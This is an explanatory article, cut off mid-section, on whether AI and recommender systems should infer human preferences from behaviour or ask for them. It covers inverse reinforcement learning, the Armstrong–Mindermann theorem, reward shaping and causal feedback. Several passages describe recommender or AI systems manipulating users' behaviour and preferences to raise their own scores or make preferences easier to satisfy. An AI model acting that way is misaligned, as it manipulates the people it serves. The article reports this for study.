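# Inferring human preferences from behaviour or asking for them, when preference and behaviour shape each other

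## Preferences, behaviour and two ways to learn what people want

Preference inference uses evidence about a person to try to work out what they want. An observer can watch what the person does (what they buy, click on or watch to the end) or ask them. This choice now matters in practice to people who build recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or posts each user sees, and AI agents, which book, buy and write on someone's behalf. Watching works well if preferences are stable and behaviour follows from them in a known way. Both conditions can be doubted, since people may come to like something because they have done it, and the system that watches them may influence what they do.

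### Preference, choice, belief and welfare

Suppose that someone opens a video app at eleven at night, taps the first clip, watches all twelve minutes and then wishes they had gone to bed instead. Their choice was to tap the clip and keep watching, which anyone could have observed. That choice rested on beliefs, such as that the clip would be short or that the good part was still to come. Their preference is the mental state of favouring one thing over another. Their welfare is how well the evening went for them, which they could also misjudge.

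Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking. This deliberately broad definition covers habits and emotional reactions as well as considered goals, so the late-night pull towards the clip and the wish to sleep are both preferences, and they can conflict. Economists often treat the satisfaction of preferences as a stand-in for welfare. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reviews the objections that people may prefer something because they have the facts wrong or have adapted to a life with few options.

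The company behind the app sees twelve minutes of watch time and little else. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform whose owner wants to serve users well but observes only their engagement. In the model, some changes to the content raise both engagement and happiness, while others raise engagement but make users less happy. Engagement can climb steadily until users abruptly quit. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), an analysis of 34,000 smartphone screenshots, provides some empirical support for this concern. Participants who began with a goal of their own that they could state were far less likely to regret the time than those who could give no reason for being there. Another defect of watch time is that it depends on the length of the video. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper on short-video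 recommendation, cites work in which survey answers revealed interest that watch time, likes and shares had missed.

### Revealed and stated preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases, which anyone can record, because nobody could measure the inner satisfaction that economists call utility. A shopper who can afford either a basket of apples or a basket of pears and takes the apples reveals a preference for the apples. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. A *stated preference* is one that the person reports when asked, whether in a survey, a star rating or written instructions to an assistant. Researchers call the asking *elicitation*.

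*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes faults in both kinds of evidence. Behaviour can mislead because people do not always act rationally and can choose only among the options in front of them. For example, a viewer who picks the least bad of ten dull clips appears to like it. When asked, people may misreport what they want, and the wording of the question can sway their answers.

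Commercial practice favours behaviour. According to Franklin and colleagues, the industry has widely abandoned recommenders that draw on ratings, because they predicted users' behaviour less well. That test is biased towards behavioural data, because records of past clicks will tend to predict future clicks better than ratings do, even where the ratings come closer to what people want.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

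The most fully developed method of learning from behaviour reverses an older one, reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and learns to collect more of it. A *state* s is the situation at a given moment, such as a position on a chessboard, and an *action* a is something the program can do there. A *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The program's designers also specify a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

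A chess program can be given a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody knows how to write down such a score for scrambling an egg. In 1998 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed reversing reinforcement learning, so that the computer starts from a person's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. He and Andrew Ng published algorithms for this method, called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists had been working on much the same problem, with much the same mathematics, since the 1980s.

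Any such explanation needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how someone with given preferences will act. The simplest model has people always take the best action open to them. Real people do not, and under that model a single slip would rule out the true reward function. Many researchers therefore use a more forgiving rule, known as softmax or Boltzmann choice:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / σ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / σ)

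Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is what the action is worth to them, meaning the immediate reward plus β times the expected worth of whatever follows. The sum runs over every available action a′, so that the probabilities add up to one. The person is more likely to take actions that are worth more to them, and a smaller scale σ strengthens this tendency. Suppose the clip is worth 1 to the viewer and going to bed is worth 2. With σ = 1, they go to bed on 73% of nights. With σ = 0.25 they do so on 98% of nights, and with σ = 10 on 52%, which is close to chance.

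Researchers differ over what the randomness represents. In the economists' version, the viewer always chooses what they most prefer, and looks erratic only because the observer cannot see everything that affects the decision, such as the viewer's mood that night. On this reading, the viewer wanted the clip on the nights they chose it. Bayesian IRL, an early machine-learning version, uses a choice rule of the same form but treats those choices as errors, in which the viewer picked something they did not want.

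To fit the model, the computer starts with a trial reward function, works out how someone with those rewards would behave and compares the result with the recorded behaviour. It then adjusts the function and repeats these steps until the recorded behaviour is as probable as the model can make it. The reward is often a weighted sum of features, such as distance and hills on a car journey. In that case, the adjustment stops when the model's expected total for every feature matches the total in the data. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps. Its developers estimated route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%.

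If the model of how a person behaves is wrong, the preferences inferred from it will be wrong too, however much data there is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who is still finding out what they like and tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who treats the early choices as nearly optimal will wrongly conclude that the viewer likes variety.

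Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at restaurant A more than twice as much as dinner at restaurant B. Both think they have a one-half chance of getting a table at A, and both are sure of getting one at B. Nate takes the risk and goes to A, while Kate chooses B. An observer who assumes that diners maximise average value, and who counts a missed dinner as zero, will wrongly conclude from Kate's choice that she values A at no more than twice B. One could treat Kate's caution as a stronger preference for reliability, but the observer would still need to know to include it in the model, and could not learn that from her choice of restaurant.

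### Russell's three principles

Russell went on to give behaviour a central place in a proposal for safe AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible* he put forward three principles for machines that benefit people, and he repeats them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine should have no objective except to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It should start out uncertain about what people prefer.
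3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

He had earlier stated the last of these more mildly. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) published, he called behaviour the "best source" of information about human values.

Much of the scheme's safety comes from the machine's uncertainty. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) explains this with a game in which a robot, Robbie, may book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room's worth to her is between −40 and +60, with all values equally likely, so booking it outright has an expected payoff of +10. If Robbie asks first, Harriet can veto the booking whenever she would dislike it, which replaces the negative payoffs with 0 and raises the expected payoff to +18. Russell and his collaborators proved that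 a robot in this position will in general let the human decide unless it is completely certain what she would do. The size of the benefit depends on Harriet knowing what she wants and acting on it.

Russell does not claim that she always will. He told Quanta Magazine about two major challenges: people's behaviour is so far from rational that it could be very hard to reconstruct their true preferences from it, and those preferences change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists a related open problem, which is how to make sure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

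### Causes, common causes and loops

In a *causal graph*, each quantity is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if changing A would change B. The graph for basic IRL has an arrow from preference to behaviour and none back. A *common cause* has arrows to both. Tiredness, for example, may put someone in the mood for undemanding comedy and also make them tap whatever is at the top of the screen. In a *feedback loop*, preference and behaviour affect each other over time. What a person likes on Monday affects what they watch that day, which in turn affects what they like on Tuesday. Preference and behaviour are *causally entangled* if they influence each other, have common causes, or both.

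*Observing* means recording quantities as they happen to occur. *Intervening* means setting one of them, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether a clip plays. The two can give very different results. Suppose a person is tired on half of all evenings. On a tired evening, they have an 80% chance of being in the mood for comedy and, independently, an 80% chance of watching a comedy clip. On a rested evening, both chances are 20%. Mood and watching have no effect on each other. But an observer will find the person in the mood for comedy on 68% of the evenings when they watch and only 32% of the evenings when they do not. If a coin toss decides whether the clip plays, both figures become 50% and the apparent link disappears.

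### The argument against relying on observation

With these terms in hand, the case against learning preferences from behaviour alone runs as follows.

1. To infer preference from behaviour, an observer needs a correct model of how preference produces behaviour.
2. Preference and behaviour have common causes. One is the *choice architecture*, the physical, social and digital setting in which a person chooses.
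3. Behaviour changes preference, because people come to like some things through having chosen or done them.
4. The learning system causes some of that change, since it decides what people see and so influences what they do.
5. Observation alone therefore cannot separate what people want from what something led them to do or to want.
6. Asking people supplies what is missing.

The argument comes from two 2022 papers with overlapping authors. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) is about systems that keep learning from their users. Ashton and Franklin argue that when such a system gets better at its task, it is hard to tell whether it has learned something about its users, the users have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. The data cannot easily show which, because the system has already influenced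 the behaviour that its developers use to train and test it. In slides for a workshop talk on the paper, Ashton and Franklin apply this to Russell's principles, which they consider hard to put into practice because behaviour and preferences affect each other.

Franklin and colleagues wrote the companion paper with Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong. They argue that changing people's behaviour also changes their preferences, and their causal diagram has arrows running both ways between the two. They therefore reject a common defence of "nudges", small changes to the choice architecture that steer people without removing options. Practitioners say that nudges merely influence behaviour. The researchers consider any attempt to align AI with human preferences futile unless it acknowledges that AI can change those preferences. They call for a new field, "Preference Science", which would also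 study meta-preferences, people's preferences about which preferences to have.

The third paper from this group, on recommender systems, is the most explicit about asking as a remedy. Some users welcome a change in their tastes, and Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They suggest that a recommender that could predict how an item would change someone's preferences should ask for consent before showing it. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them say whether they are right.

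Even if the first four steps are true, the fifth can fail in a particular case if the influences are small or the observer can measure and model them. The fifth step also applies only to observation. A company that shows clips at random to some users is intervening, so it can learn how its recommendations change what people do, but it still needs a way to infer what they want from what they do.

There is already experimental evidence against the sixth step. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, begin with a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a very long layover, which they never thought to rule out. In the experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only a subject's past choices predicted 74%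 of that subject's choices in 13 new problems, compared with 71% for an agent given only the written instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions. The subjects' writing was partly to blame, since instructions that an AI wrote in their place did about as well as the choice data. But Ellis and Huang measured success by what the subjects went on to choose, so the experiment could not have detected a choice that went against what a subject wanted.

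## Why observed choices do not fix preferences, even stable ones

The case against relying on observation starts from the premise that an observer needs a correct model of how preferences produce behaviour. The best test of that premise leaves out everything that could change preferences. In this test, a person wants the same things throughout, no recommender influences them, and an observer can watch them for as long as necessary. If the observer still can't tell what the person wants, the problem is in inferring preferences from choices, and feedback loops and common causes can only make it worse.

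### One viewing record, four sets of preferences

A video app offers a viewer the same three clips every evening: a comedy, a football match and a documentary. Over several years the viewer watches the comedy on 70% of evenings, the football on 20% and the documentary on 10%. Under the softmax rule, the difference in worth between two clips is σ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares. If σ is 1, the football is worth ln(70/20) = 1.25 less than the comedy, and the documentary ln(70/10) = 1.95 less. If σ is 2, the gaps are 2.51 and 3.89. Both values of σ fit the record equally well, because someone with strong preferences who chooses erratically picks the clips in the same proportions as someone with weaker preferences who chooses more steadily.

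Doubling every gap in value between clips leaves this viewer's ranking unchanged, so an app that serves only this viewer can ignore the doubling. But an app that picks clips for a whole household by adding up what each clip is worth to each member would give this viewer's tastes twice the weight.

The ranking also depends on the behavioural model. If the viewer tends to choose what they like less, σ is negative, and σ = −1 produces the same three shares from the reverse ranking. Few observers would assume that, but ordinary inattention can also change which option is inferred to be the favourite. Suppose the viewer notices the documentary on only one evening in five and watches it on half of those evenings. With σ = 1, the documentary is then their favourite, although they watch it less than anything else.

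| Assumed behavioural model | Comedy | Football | Documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, σ = 1 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.95 |
| Softmax, σ = 2 | 0 | −2.51 | −3.89 |
| Chooses badly, σ = −1 | 0 | +1.25 | +1.95 |
| Softmax, σ = 1, notices the documentary one evening in five | 0 | −1.25 | +0.25 |

All four rows give shares of exactly 70, 20 and 10%. More evenings of the same kind will never favour one row over another.

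### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that this rule is not enough to infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner* that turns a reward function into a policy π. The policy gives the person's action in every state, and the planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, and any pair for which p(R) = π is compatible with it. This assumption favours the observer, because someone who knows the whole policy has nothing left to learn by watching the person.

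If the planner can be anything, the policy π is compatible with every reward function R, because some planner outputs π whatever R is. An assistant cannot avoid this problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

A preference for simple explanations might be expected to remove such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, which is known as Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three absurd, or *degenerate*, pairs:

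- **Indifferent, (p_π, 0).** The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs π whatever the reward function.
- **Greedy, (p_g, R_π).** The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The person wants everything they do and never makes a mistake.
- **Anti-greedy, (−p_g, −R_π).** The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The person hates everything they do and does it anyway.

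The proof that these pairs are simple takes four steps.

1. Start with any compatible pair, which could be the true one. A short program can apply p to R and so produce π. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the pair.
2. Other short programs turn π into each degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, for instance, the program needs only to check whether an action matches π and to search for the largest reward.
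3. Together these programs add at most a small constant c to the length. Each degenerate pair is therefore within c of the simplest compatible pair.
4. Define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible, then so is (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Two changes of sign add almost nothing to a program, so a person's true preferences and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

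The third row of the table is a small example of step 4. The proof holds for any programming language in which the conversion programs are short. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the true pair, but only if they already knew the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a version of the proof for complexity measures that count running time, and reach the same result.

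They also argue, but do not prove, that any pair a human would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable planner has to include much detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would need the right size of effect for each product and perhaps each person. Judgements about what is rational also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their view of which answer was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

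These are reasons to expect reasonable pairs to be complex, but they do not prove it. The main result does not depend on this conjecture. If reasonable pairs turned out to be simple, they would tie in simplicity with the degenerate pairs and with their own opposites, and the observer still could not choose among them.

The ambiguity the theorem identifies matters more for an assistant than a similar ambiguity does for physics. Physicists can also invent rival theories that fit all possible data, and physics gets along well enough. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that discusses the theorem, considers a rival to general relativity that makes identical predictions. No data will ever separate the two theories, but anyone who wants a prediction can use either. An assistant, however, has to act on the preferences it infers. If it accepts the greedy pair, it will help the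 person carry on exactly as they are, whereas if it accepts the anti-greedy pair, it will try to stop them from doing everything they do. A related essay, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, says that the purpose of attributing preferences to people is to find out what they want so that someone can satisfy it, not to predict them better.

### How people manage to read one another

People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. If a man runs after a departing bus, waving, nobody thinks he wanted to miss it. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem.

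Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If people succeed in inferring preferences, they must be using more than behaviour and a bias towards simple explanations. They must also share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they cannot have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*. In the bus example, the observer assumes that people who run towards things usually want to reach them and that people sometimes physically fail to do what they plan.

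Under this reply, inference can work well, but a designer has to build such assumptions into the machine because no amount of behavioural data will supply them. The shared assumptions may also be wrong. Two observers with the same assumptions will agree about the man at the bus stop whether or not they understand him, and differences between cultures suggest that people share the assumptions only in part. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions would be enough, with data filling in the rest.

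### What remains unknown when the behavioural model is right

Suppose that the observer has the right assumptions. The person follows the softmax rule with σ = 1, understands how actions lead to outcomes and discounts the future by a known factor β. The observer still cannot recover the reward function. Rawat and Rust trace the problem to what a choice probability contains:

log(π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

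Choices reveal only how much more one action is worth than another, not how much either is worth on its own. With three clips, there are three rewards to find, but the shares of choices each clip receives must add up to 100%, so they provide only two independent numbers. Not knowing the absolute worth is harmless in a one-off choice, but it matters when actions lead to new situations, because an action's worth then includes the worth of whatever follows.

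As a result, a whole family of reward functions produces the same behaviour. If r is the true one, so does every function of this form:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the sum runs over all states s′, and h can assign any number to each state. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. A person with these rewards gains h on arriving in a state and loses the same amount on acting there. Over a lifetime these gains and losses cancel, except for the starting state's h, which no choice can affect.

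One member of the family explains behaviour without assuming that the person thinks about the future. It sets the reward for each action to log π(a | s), the logarithm of how often the person takes that action in that state. Rawat and Rust point out that this estimate fits all observed behaviour perfectly but is generally wrong. Like the greedy pair, it rewards people for doing whatever they usually do.

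The error becomes visible when the environment changes. At a fork in the road, a shopper can go left to a bakery, worth 2 to them after discounting, or right to an empty square, worth nothing. They go left 88% of the time. The logarithmic estimate gives a reward of −0.13 for taking the left road, −2.13 for taking the right road and zero for bread. If the bakery moves to the square, the shopper will go right 88% of the time, but the estimated rewards still predict that they will go left 88% of the time.

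Rawat and Rust describe a robotic version of this failure, from work by Fu and colleagues. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk from demonstrations, through a method whose reward depended on the training conditions. It failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. With another method, which separated the reward from the shaping term, the ant learned to crawl. The proof that this separation works assumes that the outcome of each action is certain and that the reward depends only on the state, which rules out many economic applications.

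Economists usually solve the problem by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. For example, in a study of serial fiction readers, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on the story to zero. Rawat and Rust call such an assumption "far from innocuous". A model with a wrong assumption still fits the data perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the data, and forecasts for new conditions may fail.

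Some forecasts are still correct. Suppose the bakery does not move and the town introduces a toll on the left road that costs the shopper 0.5. The true rewards and the logarithmic estimate both imply that the shopper will go left 82% of the time, because the toll changes the rewards by a known amount and the shaping terms still cancel. An observer who needs only forecasts of this kind does not need the missing information. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues on which forecasts qualify.

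Economists infer preferences in large part to make forecasts like this. Gillingham and colleagues used the behaviour of Danish car buyers, who face one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, to estimate their preferences. They concluded that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Denmark had little experience of other tax rates, so the forecast relied on the estimated preferences and on buyers wanting the same things from a car after the reform as before.

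### Wanting something or expecting it

Inferring that a shopper who turns left wants bread also assumes that the shopper knows where the bakery is. The shopper may instead want flowers and wrongly believe that the florist is on that road. The economist Charles Manski pointed out in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that many combinations of preferences and expectations can lead to the same choices, so anyone who infers preferences from choices alone must assume what people expected. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

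Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show how much can depend on such an assumption. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. She calls, although Bob has been playing with great confidence. She may want the money and trust the odds, which are strongly in her favour. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning hand. These two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions in this hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice one could find out which is right by watching Alice in other hands, such as one where she knew Bob's cards, but they add that doing so already relies on many normative assumptions.

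An observer who knows either a person's preferences or their beliefs can infer the other from their choices. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred what each server believed about where to aim. In most of life, people have no such obvious goal for an observer to assume.

Uncertainty can still help an observer infer preferences. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency-room doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who did not need it, and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats a patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If the doctor's threshold is 10%, an observer can infer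 that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Clear-cut cases reveal nothing about c. Every doctor treats a certain heart attack and sends a healthy patient home, whether c is 0.1 or 0.9. Borderline cases show where the doctor's threshold lies. To find c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, an observer needs about

log(2/δ) ÷ (p_c × ε)

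decisions, where p_c measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If there are no borderline cases, no number of decisions is enough.

An observer can sometimes recover c even when the doctor's decisions are imperfect. For example, a doctor may consider only blood pressure and heart rate. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer who knows this can recover c from a similar number of decisions. An observer who does not know which data the doctor ignores needs more decisions, and an extra technical condition must hold. But an observer who knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible cannot determine c even with unlimited data, because this limits the size of the doctor's mistakes without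 identifying their kind.

This is the most encouraging result for inference from behaviour, but it depends on the kind of assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind. Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which rules out a doctor who wants patients to come to harm. They assume that the doctor weighs the two kinds of error the same way in every decision in the sample, although the observer can estimate the weights separately for, say, insured and uninsured patients. They also assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor acts on them. A doctor who mistakes a 10% risk for a 50% risk and considers the two errors equally bad has the same threshold as one who judges the risk correctly and considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as the other error.

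An observer who doesn't know someone's beliefs may still be able to narrow down what they will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this for AI systems whose goal the observer knows. For example, a medical AI has learned the effects of two treatments, and doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen, but a different treatment is better under each. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's estimate of the second treatment's advantage must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. In other cases the limits are tight enough to rule out a decision, which could be useful if that decision is dangerous. Bellot and colleagues assume that the system makes the best choice according to its own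 beliefs, understands its training environment and keeps the same goal in the new environment.

### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

Most observers have a roughly correct model of how people choose, but such a model may not give even roughly correct preferences. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews mathematical work on this problem. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a wrong behavioural model almost always leads to a wrong reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan showed in 2023 that, where actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

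A simpler case suggests how this can happen. Suppose that a viewer picks a comedy on 99% of evenings and a documentary on 1%. Softmax with σ = 1 puts the documentary's utility 4.6 below the comedy's. If the viewer picks the documentary by accident on 0.9% of evenings, the gap is 6.9. If the accidents happen on 1% of evenings, the viewer never chose the documentary deliberately and the gap is infinite. An observer who overlooks an accidental choice on one evening in a hundred could therefore be wrong by any amount about how much the viewer dislikes documentaries.

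The viewer's favourite is the comedy in all of these cases, so an app that only has to play the favourite would do no harm. Skalse and Abate's work indicates when observers can rely on this. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, observers who make the softmax assumption will correctly identify the best actions, given enough data, only if people take the best action more often than any other. That condition fails for the viewer who rarely noticed the documentary and for anyone with a persistent bad habit.

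Schwarzer and colleagues' solution is to train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without writing down a behavioural model. They train it on examples of behaviour for which they already know the reward. The behaviour can be clumsy, or it can be a gesture meant to show what someone wants. On an earlier benchmark for learning from imperfect behaviour, the method scored close to the maximum. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were.

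This method needs the relation between reward and behaviour to stay the same between training and use, so people who make new kinds of mistakes would mislead it. The reward itself can differ from task to task. The method also needs examples of behaviour for which the reward is known. An experimenter who tells someone to move a block to a target knows the reward, but viewers' tastes can't be known this way because nobody assigns them.

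*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the optimal demonstrator with several imperfect ones and, for each, a declared limit on how far that person falls short of the best possible performance. A reward function remains a candidate only if every demonstrator is within their declared limit under it. Each new demonstrator can eliminate candidates, and if the demonstrators vary enough, the method can recover the right set even when none of them performs well. The declared limits have to be correct, and the demonstrators must share the same true reward in one fixed environment. Even then, a reward function that values every action equally always passes, because nobody can fall short under it. This reward function is close to the indifferent pair, and the method needs additional rules to exclude it.

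### Watching people in more than one environment

A better remedy for the ambiguity from reward shaping is to change the environment and keep observing behaviour. The shaping terms cancel only for particular links between actions and outcomes, so a false reward function that fits behaviour before the change will usually not fit it afterwards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the reward function, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

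Let b be the value of the bakery to the shopper, and a the shopper's liking for the left road itself, compared with the right. While the bakery is on the left, the shopper goes left 88% of the time, so a + b = 2. If they go right 88% of the time after it moves to the right, b − a = 2. These equations give b = 2 and a = 0, which rules out the logarithmic estimate that the shopper cared only about the road.

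Choosing environments well can reduce the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward. This helps in a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's weight or friction is easy but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that selects the environments. It first tries every available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide the selection. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. The loss from using the learned reward across these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn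 a reward that transferred equally well.

Villin and colleagues assume that the expert follows the softmax rule with a known σ. If this assumption is wrong, their guarantees still hold, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour. Observing the person in new environments does not solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, because the observer in their theorem already knows what the person would do in every situation.

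Cao and colleagues' proof and the active method also require the expert to have the same reward in every environment. That is reasonable for an operator who moves blocks in a laboratory, but less so for a shopper whose neighbourhood has changed. Suppose that, after the bakery moves, the shopper turns right only 73% of the time, so that b − a = 1. An observer who assumes fixed preferences will conclude that the shopper always valued the bakery at 1.5 and the left road at 0.5. But the shopper's trips would fit equally well if the shopper did not care which road they took and the move had reduced the bakery's value to them from 2 to 1.

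## Preferences and behaviour with common causes

Moving a bakery can change both the route a shopper takes and how much they want its bread. The second premise of the case against observation is that many influences affect both preference and behaviour in this way.

### Nine arrows

Franklin and colleagues propose a causal diagram that links choice architecture, capability, preference and behaviour. Capability means a person's physical and psychological skills, including strength, knowledge and willpower. Arrows run both ways between behaviour and each of the other three. Arrows also run from choice architecture to preference and capability, and from capability to preference. If all nine arrows represent real effects, choice architecture and capability are both common causes of preference and behaviour.

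Experiments provide strong evidence that preferences affect behaviour, at least if intentions count as preferences, as they do under Franklin and colleagues' broad definition. *Assessing mental health clinicians' intentions to adopt evidence-based treatments* cites a meta-analysis of 47 experiments that raised people's intentions by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and changed their behaviour by 0.36. But much of behaviour has other causes. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* pools data on 47,548 people and reports a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising, so intentions account for about 17% of the variation in exercise.

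Choice architecture must affect behaviour, because nobody can click on a clip that the app never shows. The effect of small changes is less certain. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large collection of nudge experiments and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04 standard deviations. Results varied enough that some nudges may still work, and the evidence on nudges that alter the structure of a choice was inconclusive.

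Franklin and colleagues support the arrow from choice architecture to preference largely by defining likes and dislikes as responses to what is around a person. A later field experiment provides better evidence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either a chronological feed or one in which an algorithm chose and ordered the posts, for about seven weeks in 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 users who had been on the chronological feed before, those who switched to the algorithm engaged with X 0.14 standard deviations more than those who stayed, and their policy priorities became 0.11 standard deviations more conservative. Their party allegiance did not measurably change.

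So one change in choice architecture affected both people's behaviour and their preferences. Part of the effect on preferences may have come through behaviour, since the users who switched also began to follow more conservative accounts. Those new follows are evidence that behaviour also affects choice architecture, a link for which Franklin and colleagues cite no study. In the small subsample whose feeds Gauthier and colleagues could record, the switch raised the share of posts by conservative accounts in users' chronological feeds by 9 percentage points.

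The evidence for the four causal links involving capability is uneven. Practice improves skill, and Franklin and colleagues cite research by Vaci and colleagues that follows this over the life span. They also cite Kool and colleagues' finding that people avoid mentally demanding tasks, which supports an effect of capability on behaviour. For the effect of choice architecture on capability, they cite research on how school environments affect learning. The effect of capability on preference has the weakest support. Franklin and colleagues say that people on average prefer what they find easy, and base this partly on a study of effort avoidance. But someone may like chess and still avoid it because it is tiring, so avoidance shows dislike only if one already assumes that choices reveal preferences.

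The remaining arrow, from behaviour to preference, depends on a separate and disputed set of experiments.

### A promoted video

Even when an influence acts on both preference and behaviour, it may act on them very unequally. Suppose that promoting a video on an app's home screen has these effects:

| | Not promoted | Promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like the video | 20% | 30% |
| Likers who click | 40% | 80% |
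| Other users who click | 10% | 50% |
| All users who click | 16% | 59% |

The last row follows from the others. With promotion, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, and without it, 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16.

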